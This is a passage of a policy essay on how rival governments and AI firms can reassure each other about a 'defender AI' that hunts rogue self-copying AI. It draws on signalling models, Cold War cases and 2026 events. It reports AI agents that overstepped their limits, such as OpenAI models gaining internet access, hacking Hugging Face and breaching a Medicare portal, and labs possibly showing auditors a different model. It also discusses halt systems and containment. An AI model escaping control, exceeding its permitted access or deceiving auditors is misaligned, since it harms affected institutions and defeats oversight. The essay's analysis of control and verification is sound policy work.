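Notice works well for slow changes, such as giving the defender permanent new powers. Even then, it is safest if B can protect itself once the limits are gone, as Putin said Russia could, because a weaker B would know exactly how long it had left to act.

Gates tried to set a narrow trigger in his 2007 offer. Russia could have observed an Iranian missile test without relying on American intelligence. But Gates's "and so on" after the mention of missile tests left room for argument over what else would count as proof. A trigger for a defender should be as visible to B, but more precise. For example, the trigger might be that a laboratory both governments trust finds the same self-copying AI on machines in two countries.

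Requiring B's consent before each entry would reassure B the most, but the delay could be disastrous for A. B could shorten the delay by approving some access in advance. It might list commercial data centres that A's defender may enter after a confirmed alarm, and leave out its military networks and power grid. The permission could expire after three days unless B renewed it, and A could give B a full record of what the defender did. A benign A could then start work within about an hour instead of a day, and an aggressive A would gain little from access to such a short list. The rogue AI could still hide in the systems B had left out, so B would have to search those itself.

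### When would B want the defender to succeed?

The earlier game left out the protection that B might get from the defender. In that game, B lost 10 by attacking early and 100 if it was exploited, so it could tolerate a 10% chance of exploitation. Now suppose that the defender also protects B from rogue AI, and that this protection is worth 10 to B. B would then lose 20 in all by attacking early and sabotaging the defender, so it could tolerate a 20% chance of exploitation. If the protection were worth 40, B could tolerate a 50% chance.

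The protection is worth that much to B only if B believes that rogue AI is a serious danger to it, that A's defender works, and that B couldn't protect itself as well. A defender that guards only A's networks would do little for B, and might even encourage a rogue AI to look for easier targets in B's. If B had a good defender of its own, it would lose less by sabotaging A's.

The missile defence cases show that a shared enemy can easily fail to bring rivals together. Gorbachev didn't dismiss Reagan's fear of a madman with missiles, but thought the two sides could deal with it while keeping the ABM Treaty. NATO invited Russia to cooperate on missile defence in November 2010, as SWP (2012), a German research institute, notes. Russia still worried more about American interceptors than about the missiles they were supposed to stop. In *Missile Defense*, a 2012 speech, Tauscher offered to adapt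 the system if regional missile threats shrank, but this didn't settle the dispute either.

Rogue AI might unite rivals better than Iran did, because it could attack B's hospitals and banks as readily as A's. A shared danger helped speed up the nuclear withdrawals of 1991, but A and B might not start with as much trust as Bush and Gorbachev had. B might also blame A if the rogue AI came from one of A's companies, and B could want A's defender to win only after the fight had weakened A.

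B's support would probably be strongest while the rogue AI was spreading and would fade as it disappeared. A's emergency powers should end when the outbreak does. B would need its own way to confirm that the outbreak was over, because an aggressive A could keep its defender in B's networks by claiming that a few copies of the rogue AI were still hiding there.

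## How do governments read each other's reassurances?

In the models, State B sees A's signal, works out how likely each type of A was to send it, and adjusts its trust by the right amount. People often fail to do this even in simple games. Quek's players were just as likely to back down whether or not their opponent had paid a sunk cost, and many of Yoder and Haynes's students defected when cooperating would have paid better. Real governments also hold old grudges, have agencies that disagree, and must interpret documents in a foreign language.

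### Those who need reassurance least

In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) used two survey experiments to study how the American public responded to costly signals in the context of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The signals pushed Americans further apart because the people most likely to change their minds were those who needed the least reassurance to begin with.

For example, suppose a dove in B's government puts the chance that A is benign at 70%, and a hawk puts it at 20%. A then takes a step that a benign A would be three times as likely to take as an aggressive one.

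| | Dove's trust | Hawk's trust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| After, if both update | 88% | 43% | 45 points |
| After, if only the dove updates | 88% | 20% | 68 points |

The hawk in the last row may be reasoning sensibly. If the hawk believes that an aggressive A would have taken the same step, the hawk can learn nothing about A's intentions from it. The two officials may agree about what A did but disagree about what an aggressive A would have done. Before A chooses a signal, it can try to find out what each of them believes an aggressive A would do.

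The experiments tested ordinary citizens, not officials. Kertzer has found elsewhere that elites and the public usually respond to experiments in similar ways, so the result may hold for officials too. But the Iran deal was a partisan issue in the United States, and some respondents may have been reacting to President Obama as much as to Iran. Opinions about defender AI are probably less fixed for now.

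Putting the hawk and the dove on a committee may not help. In a large experiment on group decisions summarised by Kertzer, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information. The experiment tested how people judge an adversary's willingness to fight rather than its promises of peace, but it suggests that A should take particular care over the first thing it shows B.

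### Inherent bad faith

An extreme hawk sees every friendly act as weakness or a trick. The political scientist Ole Holsti called this the "inherent bad faith" model in his work on John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Holsti coded several thousand of Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union. When Soviet behaviour became less hostile, Dulles tended to conclude that the Soviet Union was getting weaker, and his general opinion of it hardly changed. After Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles suggested that he would rather have the men on guard duty than making atomic bombs.

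Dulles had a point, since Khrushchev did come to rely on nuclear missiles. But if a government reads a rival this way, no behaviour can correct a mistake. This way of reading also breaks the rules of probability. Suppose B thinks that an aggressive A's defender would enter its networks in three years out of ten, and that a benign A's defender would do so by accident in one year out of ten. If B would notice every intrusion, each intrusion should lower B's trust in A, but each year without one should raise it a little, because such years are more likely if A is benign.

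Suppose B's trust in A starts at 20%, and one of the next ten years has an intrusion while the other nine are quiet, exactly what B would expect from a benign A. If B interpreted this record correctly, its trust would rise to about 44%. If B counted the intrusion but gave no credit for the quiet years, its trust would fall to about 8%.

That accident could be especially damaging if an AI caused it. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of a mistake, such as shooting down an aircraft, when an AI-directed system makes it. They may want to punish the rival for handing the decision to a machine. A therefore shouldn't assume that blaming the software will ease tensions.

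### Leaders and spies look at different things

Leaders and intelligence services within "B" can also read the same reassurance differently. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to study how British governments judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on vivid evidence, especially their own impressions from meetings, and on actions that fitted what they already believed. Intelligence services relied mostly on evidence of the other side's military power, which they were trained to measure.

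Neither method is reliable. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and concluded that Hitler would keep his word. Reagan judged Gorbachev much more accurately after meeting him, while American intelligence was still looking mainly at Soviet forces. Leaders in the same government could also interpret the same act differently. When the Soviet Union intervened in Ethiopia in 1977, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw evidence of expansionism, but Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought Moscow was exploiting a local conflict.

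If B works the same way, its intelligence service will count A's chips and measure the electricity going into its data centres. A speech about restraint will mean little to the analysts, and any growth in computing power will look threatening to them, even if A is using it for commercial chatbots. B's president may care much more about whether A's president seemed honest when they met. A limit on the number of copies of the defender would give the analysts something to count, but A would still have to persuade the president.

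### Can decisions at home reassure a rival abroad?

State B may be so suspicious of state A that it dismisses A's foreign policy gestures, and A may be too suspicious of B to risk making them. In "The Domestic Sources of International Trust", an article in the *American Political Science Review*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors propose that domestic policies can reveal a state's international intentions without exposing it to exploitation by its rival, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*.

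One model takes a trust game much like Kydd's and adds a variable for how much a state's payoff from its first move depends on what the rival does. If state A cuts its army, its payoff depends heavily on whether rival B attacks, but if A frees its political prisoners, its payoff depends mostly on whether it wanted to free them.

In their numerical example, mutual cooperation is worth 1 to a benign state, being cheated is worth −0.9, and cheating a cooperative partner is worth −0.1. If both sides defect, each gets 0. A benign state that is sure its rival will defect gets −0.9 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it defects. Now suppose 60% of its payoff depends only on its own choice and is calculated as if the rival cooperated. Cooperating gives it 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.24, and defecting gives it 0.6 × −0.1, or −0.06. It now cooperates even though it still expects its rival to defect.

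The break-even point in this example is 45%. In general it is *k*/(1 + *k* − *L*), where *k* is the loss from being cheated and *L* is what a benign state gets from cheating. Above this point, no first step is too large for a benign state, so the range of steps that work has no upper limit. In Kydd's game, the range becomes extremely narrow when trust is low.

Their main historical case is Gorbachev. They argue that Western trust in him began to grow before the INF Treaty, when he released the physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, let more Soviet Jews emigrate and loosened censorship. None of this left the Soviet Union much more open to attack. The CIA's senior Soviet analyst later said that by the end of 1988, nobody could very well argue that the changes were just talk. Gorbachev was also making foreign concessions in those years, so it's hard to say how much they and the domestic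 reforms each contributed to that trust.

The other case is South Korea. After Park Chung-hee seized power there in 1961, American intelligence could not rule out that he was a communist agent. Park cracked down on communists and pushed through economic reforms, and within months the American ambassador reported that the new regime offered "much hope". The United States wanted a government that shared its aims, and it took Park's repression of communists as evidence that his did.

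For a defender AI, the equivalent would be how A governs the system at home. A could require a court warrant before the defender enters a private citizen's computer, let an independent agency investigate the defender's mistakes, and take it offline when the agency finds a serious fault. If A is benign, it might want these measures anyway, and it could adopt them without trusting B. B would learn whether A's leaders accept limits on a powerful tool when nobody abroad is forcing them to.

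A government's restraint at home should reassure a rival only if it goes with restraint abroad, and for surveillance and hacking that link looks weak. Democracies often give foreigners far less protection from spying than their own citizens. A rival would learn more from domestic rules that also covered foreign operations, such as a regulator with the power to see every machine the defender has entered, in any country.

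B might also want a different kind of reassurance. A Chinese official, for example, could find the American government's firm control of its AI companies more reassuring than the companies' ability to sue the government.

An aggressive A could also pass a warrant law and then wait until it had a decisive advantage, just as it could after making small concessions abroad. Domestic measures may be most useful for helping two frightened but peaceful governments begin to reassure each other. The governments would still need to take the harder steps abroad afterward.

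### How China reads American AI

DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory in London, built AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go. As Lawfare recounts, AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and then the world champion, Ke Jie, at a summit in Wuzhen, China. Most Western viewers saw a company showing off its research. In a 2025 Columbia University dissertation quoted by Patell and Guest, W. Xiao found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power, treating the abilities of private firms as an extension of the state's.

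Patell and Guest point out that such a belief matters even if it is wrong. If China's military thinks that American companies work for the Pentagon, it will treat a company's defender AI as the government's, and may treat the company's public statements the same way.

China's reaction to American safety warnings in September 2026 fits this pattern. Three researchers at the AI developer Anthropic had said publicly that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, reported that China had rebuffed what it saw as "fearmongering". Thorbecke thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Thorbecke's later column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), added that Beijing sees the calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back.

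Guancha's August 2026 interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* opens by describing a campaign to "hem in" Chinese technology, from the blacklisting of Huawei under the first Trump administration to reports that the second had considered banning Chinese AI models. According to Di's *China's AI Strategy*, the United States pursues superhuman AI almost as a religious quest, while fearing that China will get there first. A reader who starts from these views will notice that if both countries paused AI development today, the United States would keep its lead. An American might propose the same pause out of sincere fear of rogue AI or only to stay ahead.

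But not all Chinese readers dismiss the warnings. A Global Times report, translated in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026), relayed the Anthropic researchers' concerns fairly soberly and made clear that the researchers were not describing an imminent threat. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. So parts of the Chinese system can distrust the Americans giving the warnings and still worry about the risks.

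### How the United States reads Chinese AI

American analysts also tend to see Chinese companies as arms of the state. Defense One (2025) described the DeepSeek model that surprised Washington in January 2025 as an attractive tool for Beijing's global digital strategy, and cited Chinese military analysts who hoped to use it in combat decisions. This reading is probably closer to the truth than the Chinese reading of DeepMind, because China's government has much more power over its companies than the American government does. Still, it makes Americans unlikely to take a Chinese laboratory's statements about safety as the laboratory's own opinion.

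DeepSeek also showed how long a mistaken belief can last. American Affairs argues that too many American observers had believed, against the available evidence, that China could copy but not innovate. Mistaken beliefs about China's intentions should be harder to correct than this one about its abilities, because no product launch will disprove them.

A government's reassurances can go unread by its rivals. In the same month as DeepSeek's release, the Chinese military's newspaper published a full-page article on how artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, might change war. According to *PLA Daily translation* (2026), one specialist newsletter briefly noted the article two months later, and a partial translation with errors appeared on a blog after a year. Western policy institutes gave it no sustained analysis. The article was about war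 rather than safety, but a Chinese reassurance could easily be overlooked in the same way.

Chinese officials got a much better reception for an essay published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop its own goals and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

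Other readings were more cautious. The essay could be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it didn't call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also take its most alarming phrase, translated as "intelligence explosion", to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Meanwhile, Chinese laboratories were talking openly about AI that improves itself, and one, Zhipu, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". A suspicious American could conclude from these plans that the essay was for show, just as a suspicious Chinese reader could doubt the sincerity of American companies that warn of extinction and keep building.

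Three days after the essay appeared, President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's own short record of the meeting added little detail. None of this shows whether American officials believed the essay. Given its timing, the essay might have prepared party officials for a real agreement or encouraged foreigners to think well of China before a summit.

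The essay is weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because a Chinese government that planned to dominate its rivals with AI would also want to keep control of the AI. It is better evidence that parts of the Chinese leadership take rogue AI seriously. State B has to believe this about State A before it can see any value in A's defender. Beijing could draw the same limited conclusion from the American warnings, whatever it thinks of American motives.

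### What can a sender do about a biased reader?

A could start by choosing signals that several parts of B's government can check for themselves. Suppose each of three agencies has a 30% chance of wrongly dismissing a genuine signal, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can take the evidence to the president, the chance that all three dismiss it is about 3%. But if B acts only when all three are convinced, A succeeds just 34% of the time. A therefore needs to know who in B can block a decision, as well as who might be sympathetic.

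This is a reason to offer several kinds of evidence about a defender AI. B's intelligence service could count chips, its engineers could watch a test, and its diplomats could see whether A reported an accident before B discovered it. Agencies in one government share many assumptions, so their errors won't be fully independent, and the true chance of a miss would be higher than 3%.

A also has to stop contradicting itself. A large government makes many public statements, and a hawk in B's government needs only one threatening quotation to argue that A is a threat. If A's foreign ministry promises restraint in the same week that a general boasts about what the defender could do to B's power grid, the hawk will believe the general. A can't silence its legislators and companies, at least if it is a democracy, but it can name one office to speak officially about the defender and have that office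 correct the others quickly and in public. Before publishing its commitments in both languages, A could ask B's experts how they understand the important words.

A's most useful step may be to ask B beforehand what evidence it would accept. Once B has said that 20 clean inspections would matter, its hawks will find it harder to call them meaningless afterwards. A should also ask what would lower B's trust, so that both sides know how B would treat an accident. B might ask for something that would help it sabotage the defender, such as a map of the data centres, in which case A would have to offer a substitute. If B can't name anything that would raise its trust, it is probably reading A's reassurances in bad faith, and A should put its effort into limits that work whether or not B believes A's intentions are good.

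China and the United States already have unofficial talks where experts could ask what would reassure the other side. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of such talks on AI and security since October 2019. Participants can't commit their governments, so they can say what their governments would find convincing without making it an official demand. *Governing AI before it governs us* (Jia and Wang, 2026) suggests technical safety standards as a practical place for countries to begin. An agreed test of whether a defender AI stays inside its permitted networks would be one such standard, and the experts could settle what counts as a pass before anyone runs it.

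## Can a company reassure foreign governments and competing firms?

State A has been a government so far, but a company might own the defender, because private firms do much of the leading work on AI. A company can send many of the same signals as a state, such as letting inspectors in, depositing chips abroad or publishing the rules it trains its AI to follow. But State B also has to worry that the people who make a company's promises may not be the ones who decide whether to keep them.

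### Who controls the company?

Suppose that Magma, the fictional company from Karnofsky's scenario, runs a defender in State A and promises never to enter State B's networks without consent. B is 90% sure that Magma means it, but sees a 30% chance that A's government will one day order Magma to break the promise and that Magma will have to obey. If these risks are independent, B should give the promise a 63% chance of holding (0.9 × 0.7). Even if Magma removed every doubt about its own intentions, that chance would rise only to 70%, because A's government could still force it to break the promise.

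Penalties have the same problem. If Magma earns a third of its revenue abroad, it has a good reason to keep its word to foreigners, who could stop buying. But A's government wouldn't lose those sales itself, so the threat might not affect its decision. Some Europeans already worry about the US government's power over American AI, as the title of Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026) shows.

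Magma could also be sold, and a new owner could drop the promise unless Magma had written it into contracts that survive a sale. If Magma's caution made its defender slower or more expensive, A's government might buy one from a less careful firm instead, and B would have spent years learning to trust a company that didn't supply A's defender.

A company also has to address several audiences at once. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models weren't too dangerous. OpenAI had just said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities at first. An investor could take this as news of a strong product, and an American official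 as a sign of caution. A foreign government might learn only that an American company had a very good hacking tool and was choosing who could use it.

### Brundage's case for proving that AI is benign

Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, argues that companies and armed forces both need ways to show that their AI isn't a significant danger to third parties. Without them, each will cut corners on safety for fear that the others are doing so. Outsiders would need high confidence that a developer:

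- won't cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves steal its technology and cause one;
- gives complete and accurate accounts of how it tests for risks and reduces them;
- gives complete and accurate accounts of how people use its technology;
- isn't planning to harm others, and couldn't change its plans without visible signs that came early enough for others to respond.

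This requires more than being the "benign" type in the signalling models, which covers only intentions. A company with excellent intentions but poor security would fail. The last condition is probably the hardest for a company with a defender AI to meet, because a secret government order could suddenly change its plans.

Brundage points to two familiar obstacles. The same AI can do both harmless and harmful work, and inspections may expose secrets. Companies can fool inspectors even about cars, as Volkswagen did in its emissions scandal. But inspectors routinely visit chemical factories without revealing the owners' secrets.

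Brundage proposes first working out what information outsiders need. A neutral auditor could then confirm a company's claims without publishing the evidence behind them. Regulators could require every firm to share the same facts, so that no firm would be at a disadvantage for going first. Governments would also have to track computing power well enough to rule out large secret projects.

The most unusual proposal is a global system of rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims that an AI is benign, for example by revealing that a laboratory shows its auditors a different model from the one it uses. Brundage warns that the system would need careful design to avoid encouraging people to leak dangerous technology, invent offences or put themselves in great danger. Magma's engineers might be the only people outside A's government who knew about a secret order, so a reward that encouraged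 them to reveal it could help B a lot. But an engineer who reported the order to foreigners might go to prison.

Brundage proposes testing all this first in pilots with companies, modelled on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists checked whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. Armed forces might eventually test each other's AI. Brundage also admits that some may not want to look benign, because they would rather deter their enemies or keep freedom of action.

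The definition leaves out economic harm. A company could meet every condition and still put its competitors out of business, so proof of benignness would only partly reassure them.

### Could a careless company fake it?

Rosenstock (2023) looks at the same problem from the company's side in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*. *Beneficence signalling* covers all the ways developers can convey that their technology and methods are good for society. It includes ethics principles and independent audits, but also things a company does without meaning to send a message. One of Rosenstock's tests for a signal is *fakeability*, or how easily a developer can send the signal successfully without doing what it is supposed to show.

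An expensive signal can still be easy to fake. A careless company, for example, could fund a large ethics department and ignore its advice.

Rosenstock also stresses that a signal's meaning can change as companies learn how it benefits them. Suppose 50 of 100 firms are careful, and at first only those 50 publish safety reports. Anyone who sees a report then knows the firm is careful. If 25 careless firms notice that reports attract customers and start publishing them too, only two thirds of the firms with reports are careful. Once all 100 publish, having a report no longer distinguishes careful firms from careless ones. Making the signal more expensive might prevent this, but Rosenstock points out that a firm may not be able to afford an expensive signal and still compete.

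CSET gave an early example in its 2023 report. OpenAI had published a "system card" describing the risks of its GPT-4 model, and Anthropic had delayed releasing its chatbot Claude until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSET treated the card as a signal of concern for safety and the delay as a signal of restraint. The delay was harder to fake, because anyone could see that Claude wasn't on sale, and Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. But outsiders couldn't be sure that Anthropic had waited for safety reasons.

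Competitors got better evidence in August 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to misuse. A firm that wanted only to embarrass its competitor wouldn't have published the first result. Each company also let a competitor with a strong incentive to find faults examine its models. But both companies were American, and a foreign government could learn about the tests only from the companies' reports.

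### What companies did in 2026

By the end of 2026, American companies had tried several kinds of signal, most of which were more informative to competitors than to foreign governments.

| Signal | Main kind of cost | What a competing firm learns | What a foreign government learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause and new controls | Sunk for the pause, installment for the controls | OpenAI will accept a short delay | OpenAI is trying to contain its models |
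| OpenAI's published incidents | Sunk, in reputation | Which failures to look for in its own AI | How often OpenAI's agents misbehave, if the list is complete |
| Outside auditors at six firms | Installment | Its main American competitors face similar checks | Little, unless it can see the results |
| Proposed limits on capability | None yet, tied hands if firms sign | OpenAI might slow down if others do | Its own firms might be able to catch up |

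OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The eleven-day pause must have been expensive, but even a firm determined to win whatever the consequences could have accepted such a short delay. A careless firm might also have stopped, if only because it feared lawsuits. Outsiders had no way to observe the pause, so they had to rely on OpenAI's account.

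The controls that followed could last much longer. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It requires safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use or to release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In the earlier example of an outbreak that doubles every six hours, the number of copies would grow by about 0.1% in that time. But the system works only on OpenAI's own jobs, so it couldn't stop copies that had already escaped. If OpenAI ran a defender, B would be glad that somebody could stop it, but would want to know whether Washington could order OpenAI to restart it.

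OpenAI has also published embarrassing facts about its own agents. Fortune counted 19 published cases by 16 October (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, October 2026). In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models from hacking Hugging Face. People usually believe such admissions more readily than praise, but the company still chooses which incidents to admit.

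B could test how complete the list is. Suppose B had found ten incidents through its own intelligence, and eight were among OpenAI's 19. That would suggest OpenAI had published about 80% of its incidents, and that there were about 24 in all. The 80% estimate would be too high if OpenAI mainly admitted the incidents it expected others to discover.

Foreign governments also care how soon they are told about an incident. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If a defender entered B's networks by accident, a three-month silence could damage B's trust more than the accident itself.

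Outside auditors could help with both problems. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December. Hiring them carries out part of the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments companies signed in September. Much as Brundage recommended, the six firms are acting together, so none loses ground to the others by accepting an audit. But minimum standards for the firms' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards they should check against are settled.

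The accord does much less to reassure State B. B would want auditors to report any use of the companies' AI against foreigners, but an auditor who answered to Washington might have to keep such use secret. B may also notice that Jay Clayton, who chairs the administration's "SI Force" on AI, is the director of national intelligence (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November and proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the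 next word is roughly as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This training can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A firm could therefore stay within the limit while its defender became far more dangerous, which in Rosenstock's terms makes the limit too easy to fake.

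The exchange still looks a little like the early steps of GRIT. One company made an offer, and a competitor answered within days with figures it might have preferred to keep private, though neither has given up much yet. A shared limit might appeal to foreign rivals more than a pause would, because firms below the limit could catch up while the leaders waited. That advantage would disappear if the leaders quickly persuaded everyone that their safeguards were good enough to go past the limit.

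### The cryptography statement of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

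They had promptly told the US government about the findings and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Anthropic had been more open about earlier discoveries. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected any system in use. So the company published findings that attackers couldn't use and held back those they might, as a responsible firm would. But the findings it held back were also the ones an intelligence agency would most have wanted to exploit.

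Americans mostly have to worry about a reckless company that would publish an attack to become famous or hide it from the authorities. The companies gave Americans good evidence that they weren't reckless by going to the government first and keeping the methods secret. A foreign government has more reason to fear a company that hands code-breaking methods to American spies. Such a company would have done the same things, because the National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications as well as protecting American ones.

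The public warning, however, suggests that the NSA did not want only to read foreign messages. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December the NSA urged the operators of America's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA and two other agencies also said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". If reading foreign messages had been the NSA's only aim, it would have had a strong reason to keep quiet, because a warning encourages its targets to switch too.

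Two foreign officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In an example with invented numbers, both start out 50% sure that the American government mainly wants to protect communications. The first thinks a protective government would issue a warning 90% of the time and an exploitative one only 30% of the time. Both think a protective government would withhold the details 80% of the time and an exploitative one 95%. After the warning and the secrecy, the first official's trust rises to about 72%. The second thinks an exploitative government would be just as likely as a protective one to issue a warning, because it would have its own networks to protect and rivals would soon find the same weaknesses. The warning therefore doesn't change the second official's trust, and the secrecy lowers it to about 46%.

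The missing dates make the second official harder to answer. The NSA may have known about the weaknesses for only a week before it warned anyone, which would have left little time to use them, or it may have known for months. The warning also doesn't end the danger at once. Britain's timetable gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, three and a half years after the two American companies plan to finish. An agency could also decrypt old messages that it had recorded and stored.

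### How other countries reacted

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, said on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat. The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). But Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms, and said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

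Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), an Azerbaijani news site's summary of a Politico article, describes European Union officials trying to calm the public with little reliable information. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel asked whether anyone in Europe would ever see the algorithms, and expected crucial information to arrive late. The head of the American internet company Cloudflare said his firm had received a briefing but couldn't yet share all the details.

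The Europeans believed the warning. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the European Commission said it shared American concerns and that German authorities considered shortening their own deadlines. But some Europeans were troubled that they had to depend on the United States to learn about the danger. These are press reports from a single week, but they suggest that access to the facts mattered more than friendship with Washington, since many EU countries are American allies too.

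The worry grew after reports that the NSA was considering restricting AI research into cryptography. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that restrictions could leave Americans more exposed to attack. УНН's *Европу беспокоит возможный контроль США над шифрованием из-за ИИ* (2026), a Ukrainian news agency's summary of another Politico article, says European experts fear depending on American intelligence. The companies may have had the same restrictions in mind when they wrote that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If so, they were also addressing their own government, which made it even harder for B to tell which parts of the statement they meant for foreigners.

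In China, 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic联合声明：AI发现现有互联网加密技术弱点* (2026), a report on the news site ifeng, relayed the statement neutrally and quoted no Chinese official. It included the companies' remark that American laboratories aren't the only ones. 中华网's *OpenAI与Anthropic发现密码体系缺陷 呼吁后量子密码迁移* (2026) gave a Chinese example. It reported that the developer MiniMax said its newest internal model had found several unknown flaws in cryptographic algorithms and turned theoretical attacks into ones that work in seconds or minutes. American officials would have to ask whom MiniMax had told first.

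A company with a defender AI would face this problem repeatedly, because its defender would keep finding flaws in software that B also uses. Magma could tell the software's maker and both governments' cyber agencies at the same time, rather than telling A's government first. Hackers in B would then have the same chance as hackers in A to exploit a flaw before it was fixed, so this would work best for flaws that the maker could fix within days.

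For flaws that take longer to fix, Magma could immediately publish a release date for the full report and a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents. On that date anyone could check that the report matched the fingerprint, and B would learn how long Magma had known about the flaw. A's government might still forbid the release, but B would then see Magma miss the date and have the kind of early warning that Brundage's last condition requires.
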